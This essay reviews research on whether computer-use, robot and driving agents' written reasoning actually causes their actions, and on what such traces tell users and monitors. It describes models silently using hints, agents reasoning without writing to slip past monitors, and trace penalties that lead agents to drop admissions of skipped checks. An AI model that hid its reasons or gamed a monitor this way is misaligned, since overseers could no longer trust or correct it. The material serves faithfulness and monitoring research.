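*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), a study of models that control robots and vehicles, separates two kinds of faithfulness. An observer can judge behavioural faithfulness from traces and actions alone. Testing mechanistic faithfulness requires an intervention, such as changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in a driving model's trace and seeing whether the car turns. The agreement rates that Qu and colleagues measured are only behavioural evidence, because they could be just as high for an agent that chose every action from the screenshot and wrote a matching trace that had no effect on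 those choices.

### The argument against post-hoc rationales

The argument has four steps:

1. The writer of a post-hoc rationale knew the action before writing.
2. The text therefore only had to make that action look sensible.
3. A model trained on such text learns to write text that makes actions look sensible.
4. The model's traces are therefore poor evidence of why it acts.

In these pipelines, the writer of a rationale already knows the action. The rationale should at least make the action look sensible, but the writer can often also identify the actual reason for it. Someone who opens the Insert menu during a table task almost certainly wants to insert a table, so a rationale that gives this reason is probably true. Rationales are least reliable when several reasons would fit the same click.

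Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a known answer shapes the text that explains it. They used text models and general chat questions. One measure compares the model's uncertainty about each token with and without the answer in view:

T = average over tokens of [ H(token | question, text so far) − H(token | question, answer, text so far) ]

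H is entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows with its uncertainty. A large T means the answer was influencing the text. When the researchers told the model not to reveal the answer, the text contained slightly fewer words from the answer, but T rose from 47.5 to 52.5 on their normalised scale. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it.

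He and colleagues gave Claude a similar instruction, to write as if in real time. The side effect could be smaller for GUI traces, since a click contains much less to hide than a long answer.

Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to reproduce the style of these texts, which Peng and colleagues describe as linear, confident and non-exploratory. They expect this style to fail on unfamiliar problems, where a model has to search for the answer. After training on ordinary post-hoc rationales, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics test, fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. But the training questions contained little comparable mathematics, and scores also fell, to 40.0% and 44.2%, after training on rationales that depended less on the answer. So the style probably explains only part of the drop.

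The trained model can't do exactly what the writer of its training traces did, because it isn't shown the action before it writes. Anyone who concludes that its traces are poor evidence of why it acts has to assume that its actions come from something other than those traces.

### Three equally suitable hotels

Suppose a person has to book a hotel near a station for under $150 a night, and three hotels qualify. They choose the Alder because a friend once stayed there. The recording contains only the click. The Alder also has the highest rating, so the annotating model generates the explanation, "The Alder is the best rated of the three, so I will book it."

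The annotator's explanation misstates the person's reasoning. No agent can learn the real reason, because the friend appears nowhere in the data. What the agent learns instead depends on the other recordings. Suppose there are 100 recordings like this one, all with the real reason missing from the data. In 50 of them the person happened to choose the best-rated hotel, in 30 the cheapest and in 20 the nearest, and each time the annotator gave that advantage as the reason.

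An agent that ignored the trace could at best guess the hotel with those frequencies, for an average loss of about 1.03 per choice (using natural logarithms). An agent that read the trace would know which hotel came next and could reduce this loss almost to zero. Training therefore rewards the agent for using the invented rationale, because the screen doesn't determine which hotel is chosen. On a screen with a single OK button, the agent can predict the click from the screenshot, so it gains little from reading the trace.

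After training, the agent will write "best rated" and book that hotel in about half of its runs. In other runs with the same screen, it will write "cheapest" or "nearest" and book a different one. The written reason is now a cause of the click, even though the annotator made it up. But a user who reads "best rated" may wrongly conclude that the agent consistently chooses by rating.

The trace can also omit what led the agent to its stated reason. If people often clicked the hotel at the top of the list, the agent may learn to write whichever advantage that hotel has, such as a high rating. The hotel's position then determines the text, and the text determines the click, but the trace mentions only the rating.

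### The reply that the trace comes first

The hotel example supports the main reply to the argument against post-hoc rationales, which is that a running agent writes its trace first and then chooses an action with the trace in its input. The trace can therefore affect the action, however the training traces were produced.

*ReflAct* (2025) provides some evidence from ALFWorld, the text-only household game. It compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that acted directly with one that wrote a thought first. Across 134 tasks, writing a thought first reduced the average entropy of the next action from 1.23 to 0.30. If the logarithms are natural, that is like narrowing an even choice from 3.4 actions to 1.35. Changing a thought also shifted the probabilities towards a right or wrong action, depending on the new thought.

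An invented rationale can still become a cause of the agent's action, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will. *ARC* (2026) warns that robot models have the same problem, because they can keep predicting their actions from vision without using the stated reasoning.

The agent may also use only part of the trace. In the hotel example, it could look for the name "the Alder" and ignore the rating. The trace's conclusion would then cause the click, but the stated reason for it would not.

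### Knowledge from the next screen

A writer who sees the result of an action, as in *VideoAgentTrek*, can put facts into the trace that the agent could not have known when it chose the action.

Suppose an agent looking for the table tool sees an unlabelled icon, and icons like it open the table dialog 60% of the time. If the developer keeps only the clicks that worked, and the writer of the reasoning has seen their results, every training trace can state as fact that the icon opens the dialog. The trained agent may then write this before every such click and be wrong 40% of the time. If the traces had said that the icon might open the dialog, the agent would have learned a more accurate level of confidence, and perhaps also to check the result.

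Nobody seems to have measured how often GUI traces contain such facts, or whether those facts make agents overconfident. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) proposes training models on ideas derived from known solutions. It identifies hindsight bias as a risk and uses prompt instructions to reduce it, but leaves the experiments to future work.

A method from forecasting research could provide the missing measurement. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a rationale into claims and finds the earliest date each could have been known. A claim counts as leaked if that date is later than the forecast's reference date. For a GUI trace, screenshots could replace dates, and a claim at step *t* would count as leaked if the first screenshot to support it came after that step. Ordinary knowledge of the software, such as where to find tables in the Insert menu, would not count.

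Developers can also use results in training without writing them into the thoughts. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the agent's original response unchanged and rescores it using a prompt that includes the outcome. In one example, the agent decides to take an apple from a cabinet, and the scoring prompt adds that the agent picked up the apple.

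### Tests that change the trace

To test whether a trace causes an action, researchers change the trace and keep everything else the same. They can cut it short, edit one statement, or swap in a trace from another step. Let a(x, c) be the agent's action in context x after trace c, and let c′ be the changed trace. Over N steps, the share of actions that change is

F = (1/N) · Σ 1[ a(x, c′) ≠ a(x, c) ]

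A high F shows that the text affects the action, but nonsense could do that too. If the changed trace calls for a particular new action f(c′), researchers can also measure how often the agent takes it:

G = (1/N) · Σ 1[ a(x, c′) = f(c′) ]

Suppose researchers take 100 steps in which an agent clicks to book the Alder hotel, and replace its stated reason with "The Birch is the cheapest, so I will book it." If 70 clicks change and 60 of those land on the Birch, then F, the share of clicks that change, is 70%, and G, the share that change to follow the new text, is 60%. The other ten clicks changed but did not follow the new text.

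A low F is harder to interpret. An agent may rely on its traces in general and still click OK when that is the only button. Letting the agent continue writing after the edit can also lower F. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one reasoning step with a contradictory one and has the agent regenerate the later steps, which lets it correct the change.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) applied such tests to text models by cutting traces short, adding mistakes, and replacing traces with rows of periods. The periods did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone didn't explain why reasoning helped. Smaller models often reasoned more faithfully than larger ones, and models were less faithful on easier addition problems. Both results make sense if a model relies less on its written reasoning when it can solve the problem without it. *Legibility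 is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews later research that likewise found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

### Hint tests

A hint test looks for influences that the trace leaves out. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer, and select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. They then calculate

V = (switches where the trace mentions the hint) / (all switches)

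In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) recounts. Chen and colleagues found something similar in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises both studies and reports that models often used a hint without mentioning it.

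Reasoning models may still be more faithful than non-reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but the comparison used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful even if it omits a hint that influenced the action. For instance, a "best seller" badge might lead an agent to examine one hotel more closely. The agent's trace could then accurately list the features that decided the choice without mentioning the badge.

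*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered*, from 2026, tested 15 models with cues about which option someone prefers. The models were less likely to report deciding to use a cue when it came from a tool than when the same words came from the user. They were also less likely to report it when the cue was implicit. This is a concern for GUI agents, which get most of their information from the screen after the initial instruction. However, the test measured only what the models reported and did not change their traces.

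### Tests on software agents

Nobody seems to have published a test that cuts, edits or swaps the traces of a GUI agent working from screenshots. Yang and colleagues turned traces off in their agent, which lowered its success on live tasks, but that doesn't show whether the content of the traces mattered.

Text-based agents provide stronger evidence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that had led to a different action. With the first 90% of that reasoning included, the agent's most likely action followed the reasoning in 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of matching pairs.

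The reasoning had a strong effect even when the researchers used only its first 10%. Across all three lengths tested, the agent gave an average probability of at least 0.598 to the action from the other decision and at most 0.165 to the action from its own prompt. The opening of a trace often describes the situation, so some of this effect may come from the agent accepting a false description rather than following an argument.

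*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested file-moving agents on pairs of histories that differed in which file was locked. In one experiment, the lock changed partway through. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked one in 4, which suggests that it was using outdated information. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. With reasoning written for the other history in the pair, it moved the locked file in 39 and the unlocked one in 4. This near-complete reversal is good evidence that the agent followed the content of the trace.

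### Evidence from shopping and desktop agents

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a hint test for web agents. It covers more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, in each of which an agent chose between two products. In most trials, one product had an extra line of text, such as a claim that it was a best seller. When the products had the same rating and price, these lines raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 chose the promoted product by an average of 55.9 percentage points.

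Cherep and colleagues then used GPT-4o to check which features the agents mentioned in their thoughts and notes. The agents tended to mention the features with the largest effects on their choices most often. But this compares averages across many trials, while a hint test would check whether the agent mentioned the extra line in the individual trials where it changed the choice. Cherep and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and their agents read the page's code instead of screenshots.

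Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had agents based on six models choose groceries in a simulated online shop, with reasoning either off or set to high. With reasoning, the agents chose preselected products less often (about 86% of the time, down from 92%), but chose products that other shoppers supposedly preferred slightly more often (about 98%, up from 96%). Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which is about chance.

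Turning on reasoning therefore changed both what the agents chose and what influenced them, but the comparison can't show whether their stated reasons caused those changes. Dong and colleagues cite another unexpected effect in phone agents, which became more likely to be distracted when told to watch for distractions such as pop-ups.

A correct thought can also fail to affect the action. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), a computer-use agent running on GPT-4.1 noted that uploading sensitive files to a public space would violate privacy, then uploaded them anyway. This single example doesn't show how common such failures are.

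### Conflicting results from robots

The most detailed tests use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and instructions and output movements. Some write a trace first, much as a GUI agent does. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested one such model, DeepThinkVLA, on ten simulated tabletop tasks. They renamed objects in the instruction, the trace or both, turning "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box", for example. Each row of the table covers 600 attempts:

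| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | Model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Based on the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the robot was given a wrong instruction, the correct trace raised success by 47.8 points and helped on all ten tasks. This is strong evidence that the trace affected the robot's actions. Success was still 38.0 points lower than with a correct instruction and trace, whereas Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The conflicting instruction may explain much of that gap.

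These tasks all used the same scene, so the robot could learn what to do only from the text. In an earlier run, renaming objects in the trace lowered success by 19.3 points on these tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets, where the scene or a common goal already determined more of what the robot should do. Similarly, the text matters more when an agent has to choose a hotel than when the screen has a single OK button.

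Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested DeepThinkVLA on a harder version of the benchmark and found little sign that it followed its traces. They ran the same 100 episodes with different traces:

| Trace | Success | Gripper commands that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 86% | none |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Different objects | 87% | 25.8% |
| Opposite action | 91% | 18.8% |
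| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The last column corresponds to F. The trace clearly affected the gripper, but reversing the intended action changed fewer commands than gibberish did. None of the differences in success was statistically significant. In a larger set of ordinary runs, when the trace stated an intention to grasp or release, the gripper then moved as intended in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in the rest. Some of those intentions may not have required movement yet.

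The choice of tasks probably explains much of the conflict. The renaming losses that Trinh and colleagues found average about 8 points across the four task sets. Karnik and colleagues, who changed the objects, estimated an effect between a 5-point loss and a 7-point gain. If their episodes covered the four sets evenly, the two results are close but not quite compatible. The edits also differed, since most of Trinh and colleagues' replacement names referred to objects missing from the main scene.

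Karnik and colleagues found much better evidence that the stated reasoning causes the action in a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5. In one case, the model was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green. With a corrected trace, it planned to brake, and the error in its best predicted path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

They also trained a separate model to guide each system towards more accurate traces. On 300 difficult driving scenes, this reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. The robot's statements about whether it was holding an object became more accurate, rising from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its task success rate stayed at about 78%. A developer therefore can't assume that correcting an agent's trace will correct its actions.

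### Comparing the three ways of making traces

No published study seems to have trained the same GUI agent separately with post-hoc rationales, sampled thoughts and reinforcement learning, then compared how much each kind of trace affects its actions. Any ranking of the three has to rely on how developers make the traces and on evidence from other kinds of models.

A post-hoc rationale had no part in choosing the recorded action, but it can affect the new agent's actions. This is most likely when the screen allows several reasonable actions and the trace reveals which one comes next, as in the hotel example.

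When a model has sampled a thought before its action, the thought could have influenced the action, but a matching action doesn't prove that it did. If the thought came from a model other than the agent being trained, the agent may learn to use it differently or ignore it. Sampling thoughts from the agent itself avoids this problem, though training can still change how the agent uses them.

Peng and colleagues compared post-hoc and sampled reasoning on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. Models trained on ordinary post-hoc rationales scored 44.0, compared with 45.2 for single sampled traces and 46.7 for the best of three. But the team's own two methods scored 48.2 and 55.1, even though the writer could see the answer. Both methods first outline the reasoning as general steps, then expand the outline into the full text. Seeing the answer therefore doesn't always produce worse training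 data. The scores measure performance, so they don't show which traces caused the models' answers.

Reinforcement learning can favour traces that help the agent act. With A as the advantage of an answer, the part of the basic update that changes how the agent writes its trace is

E[ A · ∇ log p(c | x) ]

If the action doesn't depend on the trace, neither does a reward based only on the action, so training doesn't, on average, favour one trace over another. If the action does depend on the trace, training favours traces that lead to success. This can make the traces more useful, but they can still leave out some influences on the action.

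*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) credits reinforcement learning with linking the robot's reasoning to its success. When the researchers changed the effects of the robot's actions, a version trained only on supervised traces lost 32.0 points, about as many as a version without reasoning (31.6). But when Karnik and colleagues tested the version trained with reinforcement learning, it still didn't consistently follow its traces.

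A swap test on recorded screens could show whether a GUI agent's stated reasoning causes its actions, and it would be easy to run because the agent wouldn't have to operate a live computer. Researchers would choose steps with several reasonable actions and replace each reasoning trace with one that supports a different action. With 400 such steps per agent, they could estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often each agent follows the new trace.

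## What traces tell users and monitors

Computer-use agents such as OpenAI's Operator ask the user to approve sensitive actions, like payments, before taking them. The user may have to decide in a few seconds, based only on the agent's own account of what it is doing. A monitor may read the same account. Developers typically have one AI model monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

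### What each reader needs

Before approving a payment, the user needs to know who will get the money, how much they will get, and what the agent assumed. If the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, that guess matters more to the user than the steps that went well.

A monitor looks for signs of trouble, such as mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can judge, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working properly.

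*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures for the text of a reasoning trace. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its output. A trace can do well on both and still be unfaithful or not match the action, so faithfulness and consistency with the action need separate tests.

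Monitoring can work with less than a full explanation. The approach in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) depends on the model having to write down the reasoning it needs for a dangerous action, in a form that a monitor can read. It doesn't require complete faithfulness, and it accepts some unwritten reasoning on tasks that aren't dangerous.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and its traces lead a monitor to flag 6 of the harmful actions and 20 of the harmless ones. A flagged action then has a 23% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for all actions. A person who checks the 26 flagged actions will catch 6 of the 10 harmful ones, even if the traces leave out most of what influenced the agent. But the other 4 have ordinary-looking traces, which give a user who reads them no warning.

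### A good reason before a wrong tap

Dong and colleagues warn that users who rely on plausible traces may unknowingly approve harmful actions. Suppose a user asks a phone agent to pay an electricity bill. The banking app lists two saved payees, with City Power directly above City Parking. The agent writes, "The bill is from City Power, which is in the list, so I will select it." It then taps one row too low and selects City Parking, a mismatch between reasoning and action called an execution gap.

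On the next screen, the agent enters the amount and writes, "City Power is selected and the amount is $48, so the payment is ready." The user sees that this matches the request and presses Approve, but the money goes to City Parking.

An agent can easily repeat a mistake because its history may record what it meant to tap rather than what it tapped, as in *OPENCUA*. If it selects the wrong payee for a payment, the user can catch the error by checking the name in the app, but not by reading the trace more carefully. An approval request is therefore safer if software fills in the payee and amount from the app instead of using the agent's description.

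### What people miss when they read traces

A milder version of this happened in a study of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that shows its plan, actions and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company run three tasks at once. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two.

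In another task, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The researchers then tested three shorter displays of finished runs, again with 12 people. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, which could explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

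In the last study, 12 new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with an improved display that added the checklist. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace (35 of 48 judgments) and 77% with the improved display (37 of 48). The reported averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so they caught no more errors with the improved one. It helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident with the improved display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

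The checklist may have raised confidence because it followed the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and ticked requirements even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting them. All three studies were small, and none had people judge answers without a trace, so they don't show whether a trace makes people trust an answer more.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people oversee an agent on 16 websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of the agent, Operator, doing the other eight, with the option to stop it. Operator's plan appeared as text beside the recording, and some people relied only on the plan.

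People overseeing Operator avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Much of the credit probably belongs to Operator. When it ran by itself in an earlier part of the study, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and paused to ask the user at the other five. Its overseers did worst on those same five:

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
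|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked box | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the individual rows are uncertain. Still, a pause for approval protects users only if they recognise the problem, and most overseers failed to avoid two of these five manipulations. Overseers reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% when people worked alone. Several had looked only at the item the agent chose.

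People who oversee coding agents have similar trouble. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily identified faults that caused a visible failure but often missed those that passed the available checks, while remaining highly confident. The payment to City Parking is the second kind of fault, because the app accepts it without an error message.

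A visible plan is more useful once someone knows that the agent has gone wrong. *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a GUI agent whose plan users can edit while it works. The agent failed to complete 26 of 38 difficult tasks by itself. With about two human interventions per task, it completed 17 of the 26 and partly completed 6 more. Experts intervened on tasks that had already failed, so this doesn't show that ordinary users would have noticed the errors.

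### Distracting screens

An agent can also pick up a bad reason for an action from the screen. *Caution for the Environment* (2024) tested agents on screens with distracting content, including pop-ups, recommendations and chat messages. A pop-up can cover the control the agent needs, and a chat message can draw it towards an action the user didn't ask for. Prompting the agents to reason in writing made it much easier for them to take in the screen, but it could also make them more distracted.

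This may be because a trace repeats what is on the screen. Suppose a pop-up offering a free trial covers the banking app's payment page. If the agent writes, "There is a free trial, which I can accept to continue", the offer becomes part of its plan and may influence the next tap. An agent that writes nothing might close the pop-up.

The trace can expose this kind of mistake, since the user never mentioned a free trial. Tang and colleagues found a similar case on the website with the pre-ticked box for sharing information. Agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 wrote in their traces that the box was already ticked, and left it that way. A monitor could have caught the problem from those traces, even though the agents didn't treat it as one.

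But most traces contained no such clue. Tang and colleagues tested six agents, and each avoided more than six of the 16 manipulations, but none explicitly recognised more than six. On a page with emotionally manipulative wording, an agent based on GPT-4o avoided the manipulation by choosing the first item with a reasonable price. A reader can't tell from this trace whether the agent would resist the same wording if the site listed the promoted item first. Operator's explanations are even weaker evidence, because the researchers had to ask for them after each task.

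### How much monitors can rely on traces

For general-purpose models, the evidence on monitorability became less encouraging during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. This helps monitors because such models are less able to omit revealing content from their traces.

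In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how training affects models' control over their reasoning traces and their ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Models that predicted text better after initial training were better at reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect traces to become less useful to monitors as models grow more capable.

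AISI's pre-release tests of new models support the same conclusion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research from 凤凰网, gives an example from mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was problems that would take the student about six minutes.

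AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. A plausible trace can mislead automated monitors as well as people. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

These results are only indirect evidence about GUI agents. But most single taps take far less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a capable agent could probably choose them without a trace. It is more likely to need written reasoning to plan across many screens, so traces are probably more useful for monitoring such plans. A GUI monitor can also use the screenshots and actions. In the payment example, it could compare the payee in the app with the one on the bill, without using the trace.

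### Training traces to look good

Developers can make traces less revealing by training them to look good. Suppose an agent pays 100 bills and fails to check the payee for 20 of them, and each time it admits this in its trace. The developer now adds a penalty to the reward:

r = R(outcome) − λ · F(c)

F(c) is 1 if a monitor flags the trace c and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent can avoid the penalty by checking the payee, which is what the developer wants, or by leaving out the admission. If it only leaves out the admission, flagged traces fall from 20 to zero, but 20 payments still go out unchecked.

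*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that rewarding or penalising the trace may make it less faithful, citing work by Baker and colleagues from the same year. Indirect pressure could have a similar effect. Training a model's final answers to please readers may also change the trace, because the same weights usually produce both. Developers may also use traces to find and fix training tasks that a model can cheat on. Over several training runs, this could favour models whose cheating doesn't show in their traces.

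There are also good reasons to supervise traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that this could teach a model to reason more safely and help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. For example, an agent may cancel a subscription but agree to share the user's data in the process. A reward based only on the cancellation would miss this, but a reviewer reading the trace might notice it.

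The effect depends on what the training rewards. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for traces that are informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which for an action a, a trace c and a context x is

I = E[ log p(a | x, c) − log p(a | x) ]

The measure is how much easier the action is to predict, on average, after reading the trace. The method needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three tested models whose traces had become harder to monitor, including one that had trained against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been damaged.

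An informative trace can still omit the real cause of an action. In the earlier hotel example, the stated reason reveals which hotel the agent will book, so the trace would earn a high reward even if it didn't mention something else that influenced the choice, such as the order of the list.

Developers of GUI agents already shape how traces read, mostly through the training text. An agent trained on text without hedging, such as the thoughts in *VideoAgentTrek*, may state a guess as a fact, so users and monitors lose a warning sign. The agreement reward that Hu and colleagues used is less likely to cause this, but it could still miss a tap on the wrong payee.

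Nobody seems to have published a test of whether training on reasoning traces makes a GUI agent's mistakes easier or harder to catch. Researchers could test this by running the agent before and after training and giving a monitor the screenshots and actions from both sets of runs, once with the traces and once without. If adding the traces helped the monitor catch fewer additional mistakes after training than before, the training would have made the traces less revealing.
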